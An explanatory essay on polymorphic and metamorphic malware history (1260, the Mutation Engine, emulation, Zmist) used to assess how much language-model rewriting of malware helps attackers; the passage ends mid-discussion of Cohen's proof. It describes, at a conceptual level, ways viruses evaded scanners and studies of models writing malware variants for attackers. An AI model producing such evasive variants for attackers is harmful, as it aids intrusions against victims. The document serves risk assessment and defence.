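# Polymorphic malware and what its history predicts about AI uplift to cyber offense

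## Malware, detection and uplift: the terms of the question

Polymorphic malware is malicious software whose code looks different in each copy but does the same thing. Virus writers developed it around 1990 to evade antivirus scanners, which recognized a virus mainly by a fixed sequence of bytes in its code. Antivirus companies learned to detect malware despite these changes, attackers found other ways to disguise their files, and both sides have kept adapting since.

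Large language models, the AI systems that write text and program code on request, can rewrite a malicious program as often as anyone asks. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026), each working version of a small data-stealing program cost between $0.41 and $0.73. This reopens the old question of how much an attacker gains from such rewriting. A file that looks new defeats one kind of check at one stage of a longer crime. Whether that helps depends on what other checks the defender runs, and on what the attacker could already do or buy without AI.

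### Signatures and the files that escape them

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) compares a computer program to a notepad that lists the steps for sending a fax. A computer runs a program much as a person works down that list. Suppose a prankster adds a line to the pad: "Copy this line onto every other pad in the office." Once the office manager has seen the line, she can check the other pads for those exact words. The words serve as a signature, a fixed pattern of bytes or text by which a scanner recognizes a known malicious file. The first antivirus programs did little more than search for signatures.

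Her method fails as soon as the prankster rewords the line to "Write this sentence in any pad you can find." Anyone who follows the new line still does the same thing, but the pad no longer contains the words she memorized. The reworded pad is a variant, a copy that looks different from other copies but does the same thing.

Virus writers automated the rewriting of their code in steps. An encrypted virus stores most of its code in cipher, along with a short readable routine that decrypts it. Each copy can use a different key, so the encrypted code looks different every time, much as a sentence looks different if its letters are shifted one place along the alphabet in one copy and two in the next. The decryption routine hardly changes, though, and antivirus researchers caught most encrypted viruses by searching for it. The drawback was that these routines were short, and a short signature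 is more likely to turn up by chance in an innocent file.

Polymorphic malware removes that foothold by encrypting an unchanging body and writing the decryption routine differently in each copy. A reusable module called a mutation engine generates these routines for any virus linked to it. The first, from the early 1990s, was itself named Mutation Engine. *Metamorphic Virus* (Konstantinou, 2008) points out that a polymorphic virus must still decrypt itself eventually to function, which exposes its constant body in memory. Antivirus companies exploited this with emulation, in which the scanner runs a suspect file in a simulated computer until the hidden body appears, then checks that body for an ordinary signature.

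Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body in each copy, so no constant body appears even in memory. On the notepad, the prank would be reworded each time instead of enciphered.

Researchers who study AI-written malware often use "polymorphic" for encrypted, polymorphic and metamorphic code alike. Hortea and colleagues explain in a footnote that they apply the word to any differing programs a model writes from one specification, including programs closer to metamorphic code. The same footnote describes traditional polymorphism as the encryption of one payload under changing keys, which by Nachenberg's definitions is only an encrypted virus. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods that security teams use as a common vocabulary, also mixes the terms. Its entry on polymorphic code, under *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), gives "metamorphic or mutating code" as other names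 for it.

The choice of word matters because emulation works against malware that has a hidden constant body, and a program that a model has completely rewritten may not have one. Someone who calls such a program polymorphic may assume that emulation still works on it. "Variant" is safer because it doesn't specify how the copies came to differ.

Attackers who lack the skill to write such code have long been able to disguise existing malware with packers and crypters. Packing compresses or encrypts a finished program, which changes its signature, according to the software packing entry in MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information*. A crypter is a tool or paid service that wraps an existing malicious file so that it looks new to scanners.

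Every technique so far changes what a file looks like, but behavioral detection is based on what a program does when it runs. The office manager stops reading the pads and watches for anyone copying lines from one pad to another, so the prankster's choice of words no longer matters. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on a computer, flags suspicious sequences and lets defenders intervene.

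### The stages of an intrusion

Security researchers divide an intrusion into stages in different ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage chain devised by the defense company Lockheed Martin. MITRE ATT&CK lists 15 goals an attacker may pursue, from gathering information about the target to destroying its data. Five simple stages are enough to show where changing a malware file helps an attacker.

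| Stage | What the attacker does | What a new-looking file adds |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Tricks someone with a message, logs in with a stolen password or exploits a software flaw | Can carry an attachment past a signature scanner; adds nothing to a stolen password |
| Running code | Starts a program on the victim's computer | Helps if a scanner checks the file first |
| Staying unnoticed | Keeps access for days or weeks without raising an alarm | Helps against later scans of the disk; does little against behavioral detection |
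| Moving on | Collects more passwords and reaches more computers | Helps only where the attacker copies the file to each new computer |
| Making money | Steals data, locks it for ransom or diverts payments | Almost nothing |

ATT&CK lists polymorphic code as one sub-technique under one goal, Stealth. The part of the catalog that covers enterprise computer systems, which includes that entry, has 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 release (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). That ratio gives some idea of how much else an intruder has to get right, though it doesn't measure importance, since a single technique can decide an attack. The April 2026 edition of MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) records the split of an older, broader goal, "Defense Evasion", into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking the security tools themselves. Polymorphic code belongs under Stealth because it hides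 from those tools without disabling them.

Many intruders use no malicious file. The security company CrowdStrike classed 82% of its 2025 detections as malware-free (*2026 Global Threat Report*, 2026). File variation made no difference in those cases. The figure comes from a vendor, however, and covers only what CrowdStrike detected, so it excludes any malicious file disguised well enough to escape notice.

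Attackers use AI most often for early work, but its use in later stages seems more dangerous. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means working deeper into a network after the break-in. Yet the use of AI in those later, more demanding stages often distinguished the higher-risk attackers from the rest. The sample includes only people whom one company caught, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

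Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "bottleneck" to mean a stage of an attack that presents the attacker with significant hurdles in time, effort or knowledge. Making a bottleneck easier to get through can change who is able to attack and how often, while making other stages easier may change very little.

Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract passwords or plant files, shows how hard it is to guess where the bottleneck lies. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda observed that language models write such messages fluently and cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint center saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The closure of Freenom, a program that gave away web domains, did cause a sudden drop in attacks counted by another organization. Writing the email had apparently never been the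 bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conceded that slow adoption could also explain the pattern, and later estimates somewhat favor that explanation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a phishing scenario shows the largest increase in risk from current AI. The question remains open because these are estimates, not counts of attacks.

### Uplift and its baseline

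Uplift is the improvement an AI system makes to what a person or group can do, but the word has no settled use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, count any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute looks at harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the gain of one model version over another. That comparison leaves out the human attacker, and a model can improve a great deal on its predecessor without helping anyone do something they could not do before.

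Measuring uplift requires a baseline: what the same attacker could achieve with the tools and services available without the AI system under test. In a controlled trial the baseline is a group of people. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 participants the same hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without, and compared how far each half got. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* instead expresses uplift as a ratio:

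uplift = mean risk with AI ÷ mean baseline risk

A value of 1 means AI has changed nothing. The ratio doesn't show the absolute increase. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a value of 2, but the first adds one successful attack per hundred attempts and the second adds forty.

For malware variants, the choice of baseline can determine the result. Comparing a model's output with an old virus in its original form assumes an attacker with no other means of disguise, but real attackers have crypters. At least one AI developer's safety policy allows for such alternatives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its danger threshold as "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The reviewers object that the policy never specifies how much uplift is material. It is also unclear whether a service that criminals sell to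 one another counts as publicly available, which matters a good deal for malware variants.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. An attacker who already has working malware and wants a thousand versions of it is seeking throughput uplift.

### Novelty and operational advantage

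Novelty is a measured difference between a file or technique and those seen before, whatever its practical effect. Researchers can measure it by comparing two files' byte sequences or code structure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the word differently, for kinds of attack that were infeasible before AI. Operational advantage is an improvement in an attacker's success, speed, scale or cost against defenders who respond.

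A malicious file can be new without giving the attacker an operational advantage. Suppose a thief has an old ransomware program, which locks a victim's documents and demands payment for their release. The target company's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software stops the program because it overwrites hundreds of documents within a minute. The thief pays to have a model rewrite it. The new file shares no distinctive byte sequence with the old one, matches no signature, and is structurally far from every known malware family. But when it starts overwriting documents, the EDR software stops it at the same point as before.

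If the victim has only a signature scanner, the thief's new file gets through. Whether that counts as AI uplift depends on what he could have done without the model. If a crypter would have got the old file past the same scanner, using the model saved him at most the difference in price.

Laboratory results can show the same gap. When Hortea and colleagues instructed a model to make its malware variants differ, the variants were so unlike one another in structure that clustering software could not sort most of them into groups. A single signature still detected every one, because the model had left the connections between the program's parts unchanged. The test covered only one program design, and Hortea and colleagues warn that malware built differently might not share this weakness. The test also could not have shown an operational advantage, because it counted an attack as successful when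 it produced a working program "sufficiently" different from earlier ones, and it did not cover delivery or behavioral detection.

Gipiškis and colleagues would call this a matter of construct validity, meaning whether a study's score measures what it is supposed to measure. There is much more data on how files differ than on how well attackers succeed against defenders who adapt, probably because file differences are easy to score, while an attacker's success is slow and expensive to observe.

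### What a comparison with earlier malware can show

Reports of real attacks do not fill the gap by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that such reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, since causes unrelated to AI may explain it. The history of malware is useful because automatic variation became available once before, and the defenders' response is documented.

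Nachenberg called the process coevolution. Virus writers responded to better scanners with new disguises, and antivirus companies then developed new scanners. He also gave a rough comparison of the effort on each side in 1997. An elaborate mutation engine often took its author weeks or months to write, while a researcher equipped with emulation could add detection for the resulting viruses in minutes or hours. Nachenberg worked for the antivirus company Symantec and had reason to think well of its methods, but his comparison accounts for the defender's response to a new attack, which most laboratory tests leave out.

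The comparison between mutation engines and AI fails where AI can do something the engines could not. A mutation engine disguised a program that someone else had written, but it could not choose a victim, write a message or find a way around an obstacle inside a network. AI agents that carry out whole attacks can do some of these things, so the history of 1990s viruses does not help predict their effects.

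A much shorter gap in time can spoil a comparison in the same way. Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it in May 2026. They found that uplift was mostly too small to tell from chance when participants attempted complete attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published by the same team four weeks later, reported that the AI systems of April 2026 had made offensive skills far more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

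## The first polymorphic viruses and the Mutation Engine, 1989 to 1993

At the end of 1989, antivirus researchers knew of only a couple of dozen PC viruses, and scanners often used signatures about 24 bytes long. The count of viruses comes from *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, written around 1993 by Alan Solomon, a British researcher who sold a scanner called FindVirus.

Cascade, which a German programmer wrote in 1987, introduced encryption. Solomon recalls that researchers then had to choose a signature from the first couple of dozen bytes, which made up the decryption routine. Encryption made infected files harder to repair, but scanners could still find them by the usual method because the routine never changed.

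### 1260 and the end of the usable signature

Mark Washburn, a programmer, wrote a virus called 1260 whose decryption routine itself varied from one infection to the next. He built it from an older virus, Vienna, whose code had appeared in a book. Fridrik Skulason, an antivirus developer, analyzed 1260 in Virus Bulletin (1990), the field's trade journal. He found that the decryption routine closely resembled Cascade's, but that the virus scattered a random number of useless instructions among the working ones and sometimes changed their order. The longest run of bytes common to all infected files was three bytes long. According to Solomon, Washburn's later V2P6 reduced it to one.

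Such short signatures are useless because they often match by chance. A three-byte sequence has about 16.8 million possible values, so an 80-megabyte disk full of random data would contain any given one about five times, and any given two-byte sequence more than 1,200 times. A given 24-byte sequence would practically never appear. Real programs are not random, and some short sequences are much more common in them than in random data.

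Scanner makers therefore had to write logical tests. Skulason pointed out that 1260 always attached itself at the same distance from the end of a file, and that its few essential instructions always appeared, in some order, within the first 39 bytes of the virus. A program could check for those regularities without matching a fixed sequence of bytes. But many companies had never analyzed viruses themselves. Solomon writes that they took their signatures from *Virus Bulletin*, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product, and no signature existed for 1260.

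Some of those companies were still struggling two years later. In June 1992 Virus Bulletin (1992) tested 17 scanners on 50 copies of V2P6. Ten found every copy, three missed between one and ten, and four, including IBM's, found none. The logical tests also raised the risk of false alarms, since the more forms a virus can take, the more likely a harmless program is to resemble one of them. Solomon thought a false alarm could cause a user as much trouble as a real infection.

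Accounts differ on which polymorphic virus came first. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) named Flip, from July 1990. But two virus reports, *First Report on 1260, aka V2P1* and *1260 virus*, date 1260 to January 1990, and Skulason's analysis of it appeared four months before Flip. Washburn may have written 1260 in late 1989.

The 1260 virus and its successors hardly spread, because they were based on the Vienna virus, which was not very infectious. The first polymorphic virus to reach many users was Tequila, in April 1991. According to Solomon, a friend of its Swiss author stole it and planted it on the master disks of his father, who sold shareware. A few scanners detected Tequila by May, but it took until September for all the major ones to detect it reliably. Polymorphism made the virus hard to detect for up to five months, but it reached many users through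 the infected disks.

### A rare skill in a reusable module

Polymorphic viruses remained few for some time because designing one took considerable skill, according to *Polymorphic Generators*, an undated antivirus text. Washburn had published his source code, and researchers expected imitators. Solomon saw other virus writers take up the idea, but apparently nobody used the code.

The Mutation Engine came in a more convenient form. Its author, a Bulgarian virus writer who called himself Dark Avenger, distributed it as a module of about two kilobytes with detailed instructions and a sample virus. A programmer could link the module to a quite ordinary virus, which then copied the engine along with itself into each file it infected.

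As far as the contemporary record shows, the Mutation Engine was released in January 1992, although both *Polymorphic Generators* and *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review* date it to 1991. Solomon's more detailed chronology suggests how the earlier date arose: Dark Avenger announced a virus with four billion forms in 1991, but the engine appeared instead the following January. On 10 February 1992 Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian researcher at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, confirmed that he had a copy and that it was circulating on several bulletin boards where virus writers traded code.

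Bontchev's message survives in 40Hex (1992), a magazine for virus writers that reprinted it along with press coverage of the engine. He was impressed that the engine could express the same calculation in different ways as well as pad a routine with useless instructions, and he called the most variable of the earlier viruses a toy beside it. He first wrote that anybody could now use it to create a virus, then added that the user needed some experience with assembly language, the low-level code in which people wrote most viruses, though he expected even unskilled groups to have only a little trouble. He knew of just two viruses that used the engine, and thought both too silly to pose a serious threat. He also predicted, most importantly in hindsight, that once researchers learned to recognize the engine, they would be able to detect any new virus built with it.

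### The forecasts of 1992

Others were less calm. Steve Gibson, a software developer with a column in the magazine *InfoWorld*, wrote that the game had changed forever and that scanning for known viruses was "fundamentally a dead end". John McAfee, whose company McAfee Associates sold the scanner SCAN, told the newspaper *Newsday* in April that the engine was "turning the virus world upside down". 40Hex reprinted both pieces.

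The forecast of exponential growth also came from McAfee. In a statement of 11 May 1992, reproduced in *The Engine that Kills! A Mutating Menance!* (Bishop, 1992), the company's vice president William McKiernan said 10 to 20 conventional viruses were arriving each week. He expected the Mutation Engine to "increase this problem exponentially for those with unprotected systems", and said anyone with a modem could be in the virus business overnight. Yet he did not expect a widespread problem for some time. He also promoted McAfee's scanner, assuring customers that it already caught every form the engine could produce.

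Jim Bates made a more exact forecast in *Virus Bulletin* the following month. If there were 1,000 known viruses in June 1992 and the number kept doubling every six months, there would be more than a million by June 1997. His forecast covered all kinds of viruses, though he also thought the engine heralded "the rapid demise of many scanner programs". Actual growth was slower. By Solomon's rough figures, the number of viruses doubled from 1,500 in mid-1992 to 3,000 in mid-1993, whereas at Bates's rate it would have quadrupled.

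Much of that growth needed no engine, because writers were already producing variants by hand with little effort. The exchange boards gave full access to people who uploaded a new virus, and Solomon describes how a visitor could download some source code, make a few simple changes and upload the result.

Solomon told The Christian Science Monitor in May that the Mutation Engine was "not a threat", although he called polymorphic viruses in general "a major pain". Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, reported that he could find infected files by looking for the engine instead of the virus. Ross Greenberg, who wrote the scanner in a product called Virex, complained in *Virus Bulletin* that the hype was "sort of silly". Polymorphic viruses had existed for over two years, and those built with the engine were not widespread.

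User reports supported Greenberg on the last point. British users reported 50 virus incidents to *Virus Bulletin* in April 1992, and none involved a virus built with the Mutation Engine. But this is a small sample from one country, taken only three months after the release, and people seldom report a virus that their scanner cannot find.

Nearly everyone who made a public forecast in 1992, whether sceptical or alarmist, sold antivirus software. There had been a similar alarm in March, when an American vendor predicted that the Michelangelo virus would disable five million computers. Solomon estimated that it hit between 5,000 and 10,000.

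### What the first tests found

Bontchev, who worked at a university, supplied better evidence by testing three scanners on about 9,469 variants of a virus that used the engine. *A Discussion of Polymorphism* (Watson, 1992) reports preliminary results from the end of May, in which McAfee's SCAN missed 0.04% of the variants, Skulason's F-Prot missed 0.14% and Solomon's FindVirus missed 7.86%. VIRUS-L Digest (1992), an electronic forum on viruses, lists the number of missed variants as 4, 13 and 744, respectively.

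The version of FindVirus that missed 744 used detection data from 15 May, four days before the Monitor printed Solomon's opinion that the engine was no threat. McKiernan's assurance that SCAN caught everything was also wrong, though SCAN missed only four files.

A bulletin in McAfee's name soon advertised the result as 99.95% effectiveness, though the company told Bontchev that the bulletin was not its own. Bontchev objected that all three scanners had failed. He argued that a rate of 90% might be acceptable across a collection of different viruses, but for a single virus "you either detect it (in its ALL instances), or you don't". In further tests, Greenberg's Virex missed 664 variants, or 7%, and an updated FindVirus, with data from 3 June, missed one. Two other programs caught every variant. The author of one had based it on a full analysis of what the engine could generate.

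Bontchev acknowledged that a scanner with a perfect score might still miss some variants that his tests had failed to reveal. If the 9,469 variants tested were a fair random sample, a scanner that caught them all could still, at 95% confidence, have a true miss rate of up to about 0.03%. That limit is not much lower than SCAN's 0.04%.

Other accounts give higher miss rates. *Hunting for Metamorphic*, a later paper, reports that misses in Bontchev's tests were occasionally as high as 10%. This agrees with Solomon's memory that the better companies quickly shipped a detector that found between 90% and 99% of cases, then replaced it with one that found them all.

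Skulason described a worse failure in *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*. One company obtained the samples of a polymorphic virus that reviewers were about to use to compare products. It apparently added signatures for those files and scored 100%. A later examination showed that its scanner detected only 5% of the virus's forms.

### Why a small miss rate matters

Even a 1% miss rate matters, because a virus in a single missed file can copy itself across the disk and restart the outbreak. In an office with 1,000 infected program files, there was about a one in three chance of missing at least one at SCAN's measured miss rate. The chance was three in four at F-Prot's rate, and at FindVirus's rate a miss was practically certain.

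Repeated cleaning then makes matters worse. Let *m* be the share of infected files that a scanner misses. The user replaces every file the scanner flags with a clean backup and leaves the others alone. The virus spreads from the overlooked files and infects all the clean ones again, each in a new form, and the scanner misses the same share of these. But the files it missed the first time are still there. After *n* rounds:

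share of files with an undetected infection = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a scanner misses 1% of 1,000 infected files, 10 infections survive the first round. The virus then reinfects the other 990, and the scanner misses about 10 of those, which raises the number of surviving infections to about 20. The table uses the same formula with the miss rates from 1992.

| Miss rate | Undetected after 10 rounds | Rounds until half the files carry an undetected infection |
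|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (SCAN) | 0.4% | about 1,640 |
| 0.14% (F-Prot) | 1.4% | about 500 |
| 1% (Solomon's illustration) | 10% | 69 |
| 7.86% (FindVirus) | 56% | 9 |
| 10% (highest figure later recalled) | 65% | 7 |

Solomon noticed that this would mislead the user. The scanner flags 990 files in the first round, then 980, then 970. The virus seems to be dying out, and when the scanner stops flagging files, the user concludes that it is gone. By then every program on the disk carries a form of the virus that the scanner cannot detect.

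The formula describes a bad case, because it assumes that the virus reaches every clean file between scans and that nobody updates the scanner. In practice, FindVirus went from 744 misses to one in less than three weeks, and such an update would expose nearly all the hidden infections at once. The danger was greatest for people who often cleaned their disks but rarely updated their scanner, because each round of cleaning selected for the forms the scanner could not find.

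### How many viruses used the engine

Far fewer viruses were built with the Mutation Engine than expected. Bontchev knew of two in February 1992, and Solomon put the number at a dozen or two about a year later. *Polymorphic Generators* counts 33, and only about 100 for all such engines together. The text has no named author, publisher or date, but it is probably later than Solomon's history, which stops in mid-1993, because it lists several engines that the history does not. The two counts would be about 1% and 3% of the 3,000 viruses Solomon reported for mid-1993. The true shares were probably lower, since the total kept growing.

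*Polymorphic Generators* gives one explanation, which is that the engine still required skill. Linking it to a virus meant changing the virus's own code, which put it beyond the ordinary enthusiast. But the paper also says that the instructions allowed people with even limited assembly experience to manage, which weakens this explanation. Other tools of the period also suggest that skill was not the only limit. In August 1992 virus writers began to release kits that, in Solomon's words, let "anyone who could use a computer" write a virus. Over the next twelve months people made dozens of viruses with these kits, a similar number to those made with the engine, even though the kits required almost no skill.

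Size was another obstacle, because the engine made viruses longer and some viruses had to fit in a disk's boot sector, the small area a computer reads when it starts up. *Polymorphic Generators* records no boot-sector virus disguised by an engine. This mattered because boot-sector viruses spread well. Two of them, Form and New Zealand II, accounted for 20 of the 50 British incidents in April 1992.

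The most important reason was probably that scanners could detect the engine itself. Bontchev had predicted in February that a scanner able to detect one virus built with the Mutation Engine could detect the others fairly easily, and Solomon believed that virus writers quickly worked this out for themselves. A plain, unencrypted virus might go undetected for some weeks until a researcher extracted a signature, but after the summer of 1992 good scanners already recognized a new virus that used the engine.

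Skulason explains the method that scanner makers developed for this purpose. The scanner initially treated a file as infected and followed the suspected decryption routine one instruction at a time. It cleared the file as soon as it found an instruction that the engine could never have produced, and reported an infection if it reached the end of the routine without finding one. The method did not depend on which virus the routine decrypted, because it examined only the routine.

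But a scanner that recognized only the engine could not reliably tell the user which virus was present. It also could not repair the file, because the original bytes it needed were inside the encrypted part. And the detection work applied to only one engine. A group in the Netherlands released the Trident Polymorphic Engine, which Solomon found much harder to detect reliably than Dark Avenger's and very likely to cause false alarms. At least two more engines followed by the middle of 1993. Each new engine gave virus writers another way to evade detection, and every scanner maker had to work out how to detect it from scratch.

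Polymorphism did not defeat checksumming programs, which recorded a numerical fingerprint of each file and raised an alarm when the file changed, whatever the new code looked like. Their weaknesses included false alarms when programs legitimately altered themselves, and they could miss viruses that hid their changes from the operating system. Polymorphism was designed to evade scanners, which were what most people used.

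### The cost to small antivirus companies

The Mutation Engine did more lasting harm to the weaker scanner makers than to their customers' computers. Solomon writes that each polymorphic virus took a researcher more than a few hours, and that most scanners needed new program code to detect it, which had to be debugged and tested. An ordinary virus required little more than a new entry in a list. He estimated that there were only 10 to 15 first-class antivirus researchers in the world, and that most companies employed one or none.

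*Virus Bulletin*'s editorial of June 1992 reported that about 100 companies were competing for a market of some 100 million PCs, and that keeping a scanner current took hundreds of hours of work a month. It forecast that development costs would exceed revenue at many of these companies and that far fewer scanners would remain in three years. Solomon observed that some companies did give up their own research and license a scanner from a stronger competitor.

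Early in 1993 XTree became the first major company to leave the antivirus business. Its scanner had found none of the 150 polymorphic infections in *Virus Bulletin*'s test the previous June, though XTree had not supplied an up-to-date version. Polymorphism alone does not explain its departure. The number of new viruses was also raising every antivirus company's costs, and the editorial had warned about price cutting and poor management.

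The antivirus industry took five months to detect Tequila reliably, and several more to produce the first adequate detectors for the Mutation Engine. Generic decryption, which relies on emulation, later spared researchers much of the work on each new engine. In January 1997 Nachenberg wrote that many antivirus programs were starting to use it, and that it detected even the most complex polymorphic viruses quickly and at reasonable cost.

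## Emulation, metamorphic viruses and the proven limits of detection, 1993 to 2006

According to Nachenberg, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the PC operating system of the time, by November 1996. Only a small minority were polymorphic, but these took a disproportionate share of researchers' time. Each complex mutation engine still needed its own detection program, which could take a researcher days or months to write and often slowed the whole scanner down. Around 1995, several antivirus companies began to build generic decryption into their scanners, which removed most of this work.

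### How generic decryption works

Generic decryption exploits the fact that a polymorphic virus must decrypt itself before it can spread. Nachenberg describes a scanner with three parts: an emulator that simulates a computer, an ordinary signature scanner, and a control module that determines when to stop the emulation.

1. The scanner loads the suspect file into the simulated computer, where nothing the file does can affect the real one.
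2. The emulator carries out the program's instructions, starting from the first. In an infected file these soon lead to the decryption routine, which begins to restore the body.
3. At regular intervals the signature scanner searches the parts of simulated memory that the program has changed.
4. If a signature turns up, the scanner reports the virus by name. If none does, the control module either lets the program run on or gives up and passes the file as clean.

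In the notepad analogy, the office manager gives the pad to an assistant in an empty room, waits for the assistant to decipher the hidden line, and then reads the line.

Some engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of different decryption routines, or at least 10²⁷. A scanner testing a billion per second would need about 32 billion years to get through them all. But every working routine produced the same virus body, so a researcher needed only one signature, taken from that body.

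The decrypted body also let scanners identify the exact virus, which they could not do when they recognized only the engine. False alarms became much less likely, because the body rarely looked like anything in an innocent program.

Nachenberg reported that a researcher could update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus within minutes or hours, instead of the days or months it had taken before. He gave no measurements, and his ranges allow anything from a modest gain (one day to a few hours) to a gain of several thousandfold (a month to a few minutes). Either way, most polymorphic viruses now took antivirus companies little more work to handle than ordinary ones.

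### Scanning time against missed viruses

The control module was the hardest part to design. It has to stop running each file at some point, because most files are clean and a clean file never produces a signature, however long it runs.

Nachenberg illustrated the choice with two extremes. Emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but a disk with 1,000 programs would take three and a half days to scan. A limit of 15 instructions would make the scan very fast but miss viruses whose decryption routines contained enough useless instructions to outlast it. Virus writers had first used such padding to break up signatures, as in the 1260 virus, and it now also helped them evade emulators. Every increase in the limit catches some more viruses but also makes all the clean files take longer to scan. In 1997 researchers had not agreed on how to set the limit,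 and each product did it differently.

The problem persisted as computers became faster. In October 2000 two virus writers released Bistro, a Windows virus that could make an emulator repeat pointless code millions of times before it reached the virus itself. *Defeating polymorphism* (Stepan, 2005) still described emulation as so much slower than a real processor that a very complex virus would take unreasonably long to decrypt. Stepan, who worked at Microsoft, proposed translating the suspect code into instructions that the real processor could run safely at close to full speed. A scanner could then follow a program much further in the same time, though it would still have to stop at some point.

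An emulator that imitated one processor might also fail to run a virus written for an older model. Nachenberg calculated that covering every major type of processor would mean emulating each file 20 times. Researchers could still write detection programs by hand for the viruses that emulators missed, if there were only a few.

### Viruses without a constant body

In *Hunting for Metamorphic* (2001), Symantec researchers Péter Ször and Peter Ferrie wrote that most polymorphic viruses had come to seem "boring", because scanners with an emulator handled them relatively easily. Metamorphic viruses were the next challenge. Emulation works only if the virus's constant body, or a long enough piece of it, is decrypted in memory at some point. This never happens with a complex metamorphic virus, because it has no constant body to decrypt.

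The viruses that Ször and Ferrie examined differed a great deal in how thoroughly they changed.

| Virus | What changed between copies | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| BadBoy (DOS) | The order of eight subroutines | Search strings |
| Regswap (1998) | Which of the processor's small storage slots each instruction used | A search string with gaps for the changing bytes |
| Ghost (2000) | The order of ten subroutines | Search strings |
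| Zperm (2000) | Jumps and useless instructions between the working ones, and some substitutions | Analysis of the instructions; no search string worked, even in memory |
| Zmist (2001) | Similar changes, with the virus woven into the code of the infected program | Analysis of the instructions, with help from an emulator |

A subroutine is a self-contained block of a program. A virus that can put *n* subroutines in any order has *n*! possible forms, which is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. BadBoy's eight subroutines gave 8! = 40,320 forms and Ghost's ten gave 10! = 3,628,800. Search strings still found both viruses, because shuffling didn't change the contents of each subroutine, and a string taken from inside one appeared in every form. Ghost had 90 times as many forms as BadBoy but didn't require a better scanner, so the number of forms is a poor guide to how hard a virus is to detect.

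Zperm was harder to detect because it made its changes between individual instructions, which would almost certainly interrupt any search string long enough to be reliable. The working instructions still ran in the same order, though, and a scanner could recover that order by separating the code into instructions, skipping the padding and following the jumps. This was enough to detect a similar virus called Puron.

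This kind of detection had drawbacks. Ször and Ferrie warned that shortcuts often led to an unacceptable number of false alarms. For example, one form of Zmist left part of an infected file much larger in memory than on disk, but ordinary file compression does the same. Proper detection routines took time to run. Detecting a single virus that existed only in researchers' collections could easily slow a scanner by 5 to 15%, so if the delays added up, ten such viruses would make a scan 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Most scanners also occasionally missed copies of ACG, an older metamorphic virus, even though Virus Bulletin regularly used it in tests.

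### The writer's costs and the analyst's in 2001

Ször and Ferrie estimated that a new polymorphic virus took its writer weeks or months, while a researcher might deal with it in a few minutes or a few days. Nachenberg had made nearly the same comparison four years earlier, but his upper estimate for the researcher was hours rather than days. All three worked for Symantec, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

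The writer was also at a disadvantage because the virus often had too many bugs to spread, and because there were surprisingly few efficient engines the writer could borrow instead of building one.

The comparison appears in a paper about metamorphic viruses, but Ször and Ferrie gave no such figures for them. Their other remarks suggest that the analyst's advantage was smaller against these viruses. Some scanners could not receive a new detection routine through an ordinary database update, so their users might wait several weeks or months for a new version on every platform, even if the researcher had finished quickly. Virus writers could also share their work. Zperm's engine was available to others, and Bistro's writers used it.

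The Bistro virus rewrote part of each program it infected as well as its own code. Ször and Ferrie argued that if a virus or worm did this to other malicious programs, old viruses would keep turning into new ones without human intervention. They called the result "the ultimate virus generator" and expected it to yield a virtually endless supply of viruses that no scanner could yet detect. People now have a similar fear about language models, though a model can make larger changes than Bistro could.

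Ször and Ferrie's evidence for the danger was mostly about what the technique could do. The metamorphic viruses of the DOS period had not become a significant problem for users. Hybris, a worm that could download new components, had a metamorphic module, but its writers had made the module for testing and nobody had found it in circulation. Ször and Ferrie expected this to change because company networks would give metamorphic worms a fast way to spread. *Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses* (Wong, 2006) singled out two outbreaks for their cost: Melissa in 1999, at close to $80 million, and Code Red in 2001, at over $2 billion. Neither was metamorphic. Two examples prove little, but they fit the pattern of Tequila, whose reach depended on how it traveled.

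### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Detection is in one sense impossible in principle, which makes an endless supply of variants matter more. Fred Cohen, who had built an experimental virus in November 1983, proved this before the first polymorphic virus existed. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as any program that can insert a copy of itself, possibly altered, into other programs.

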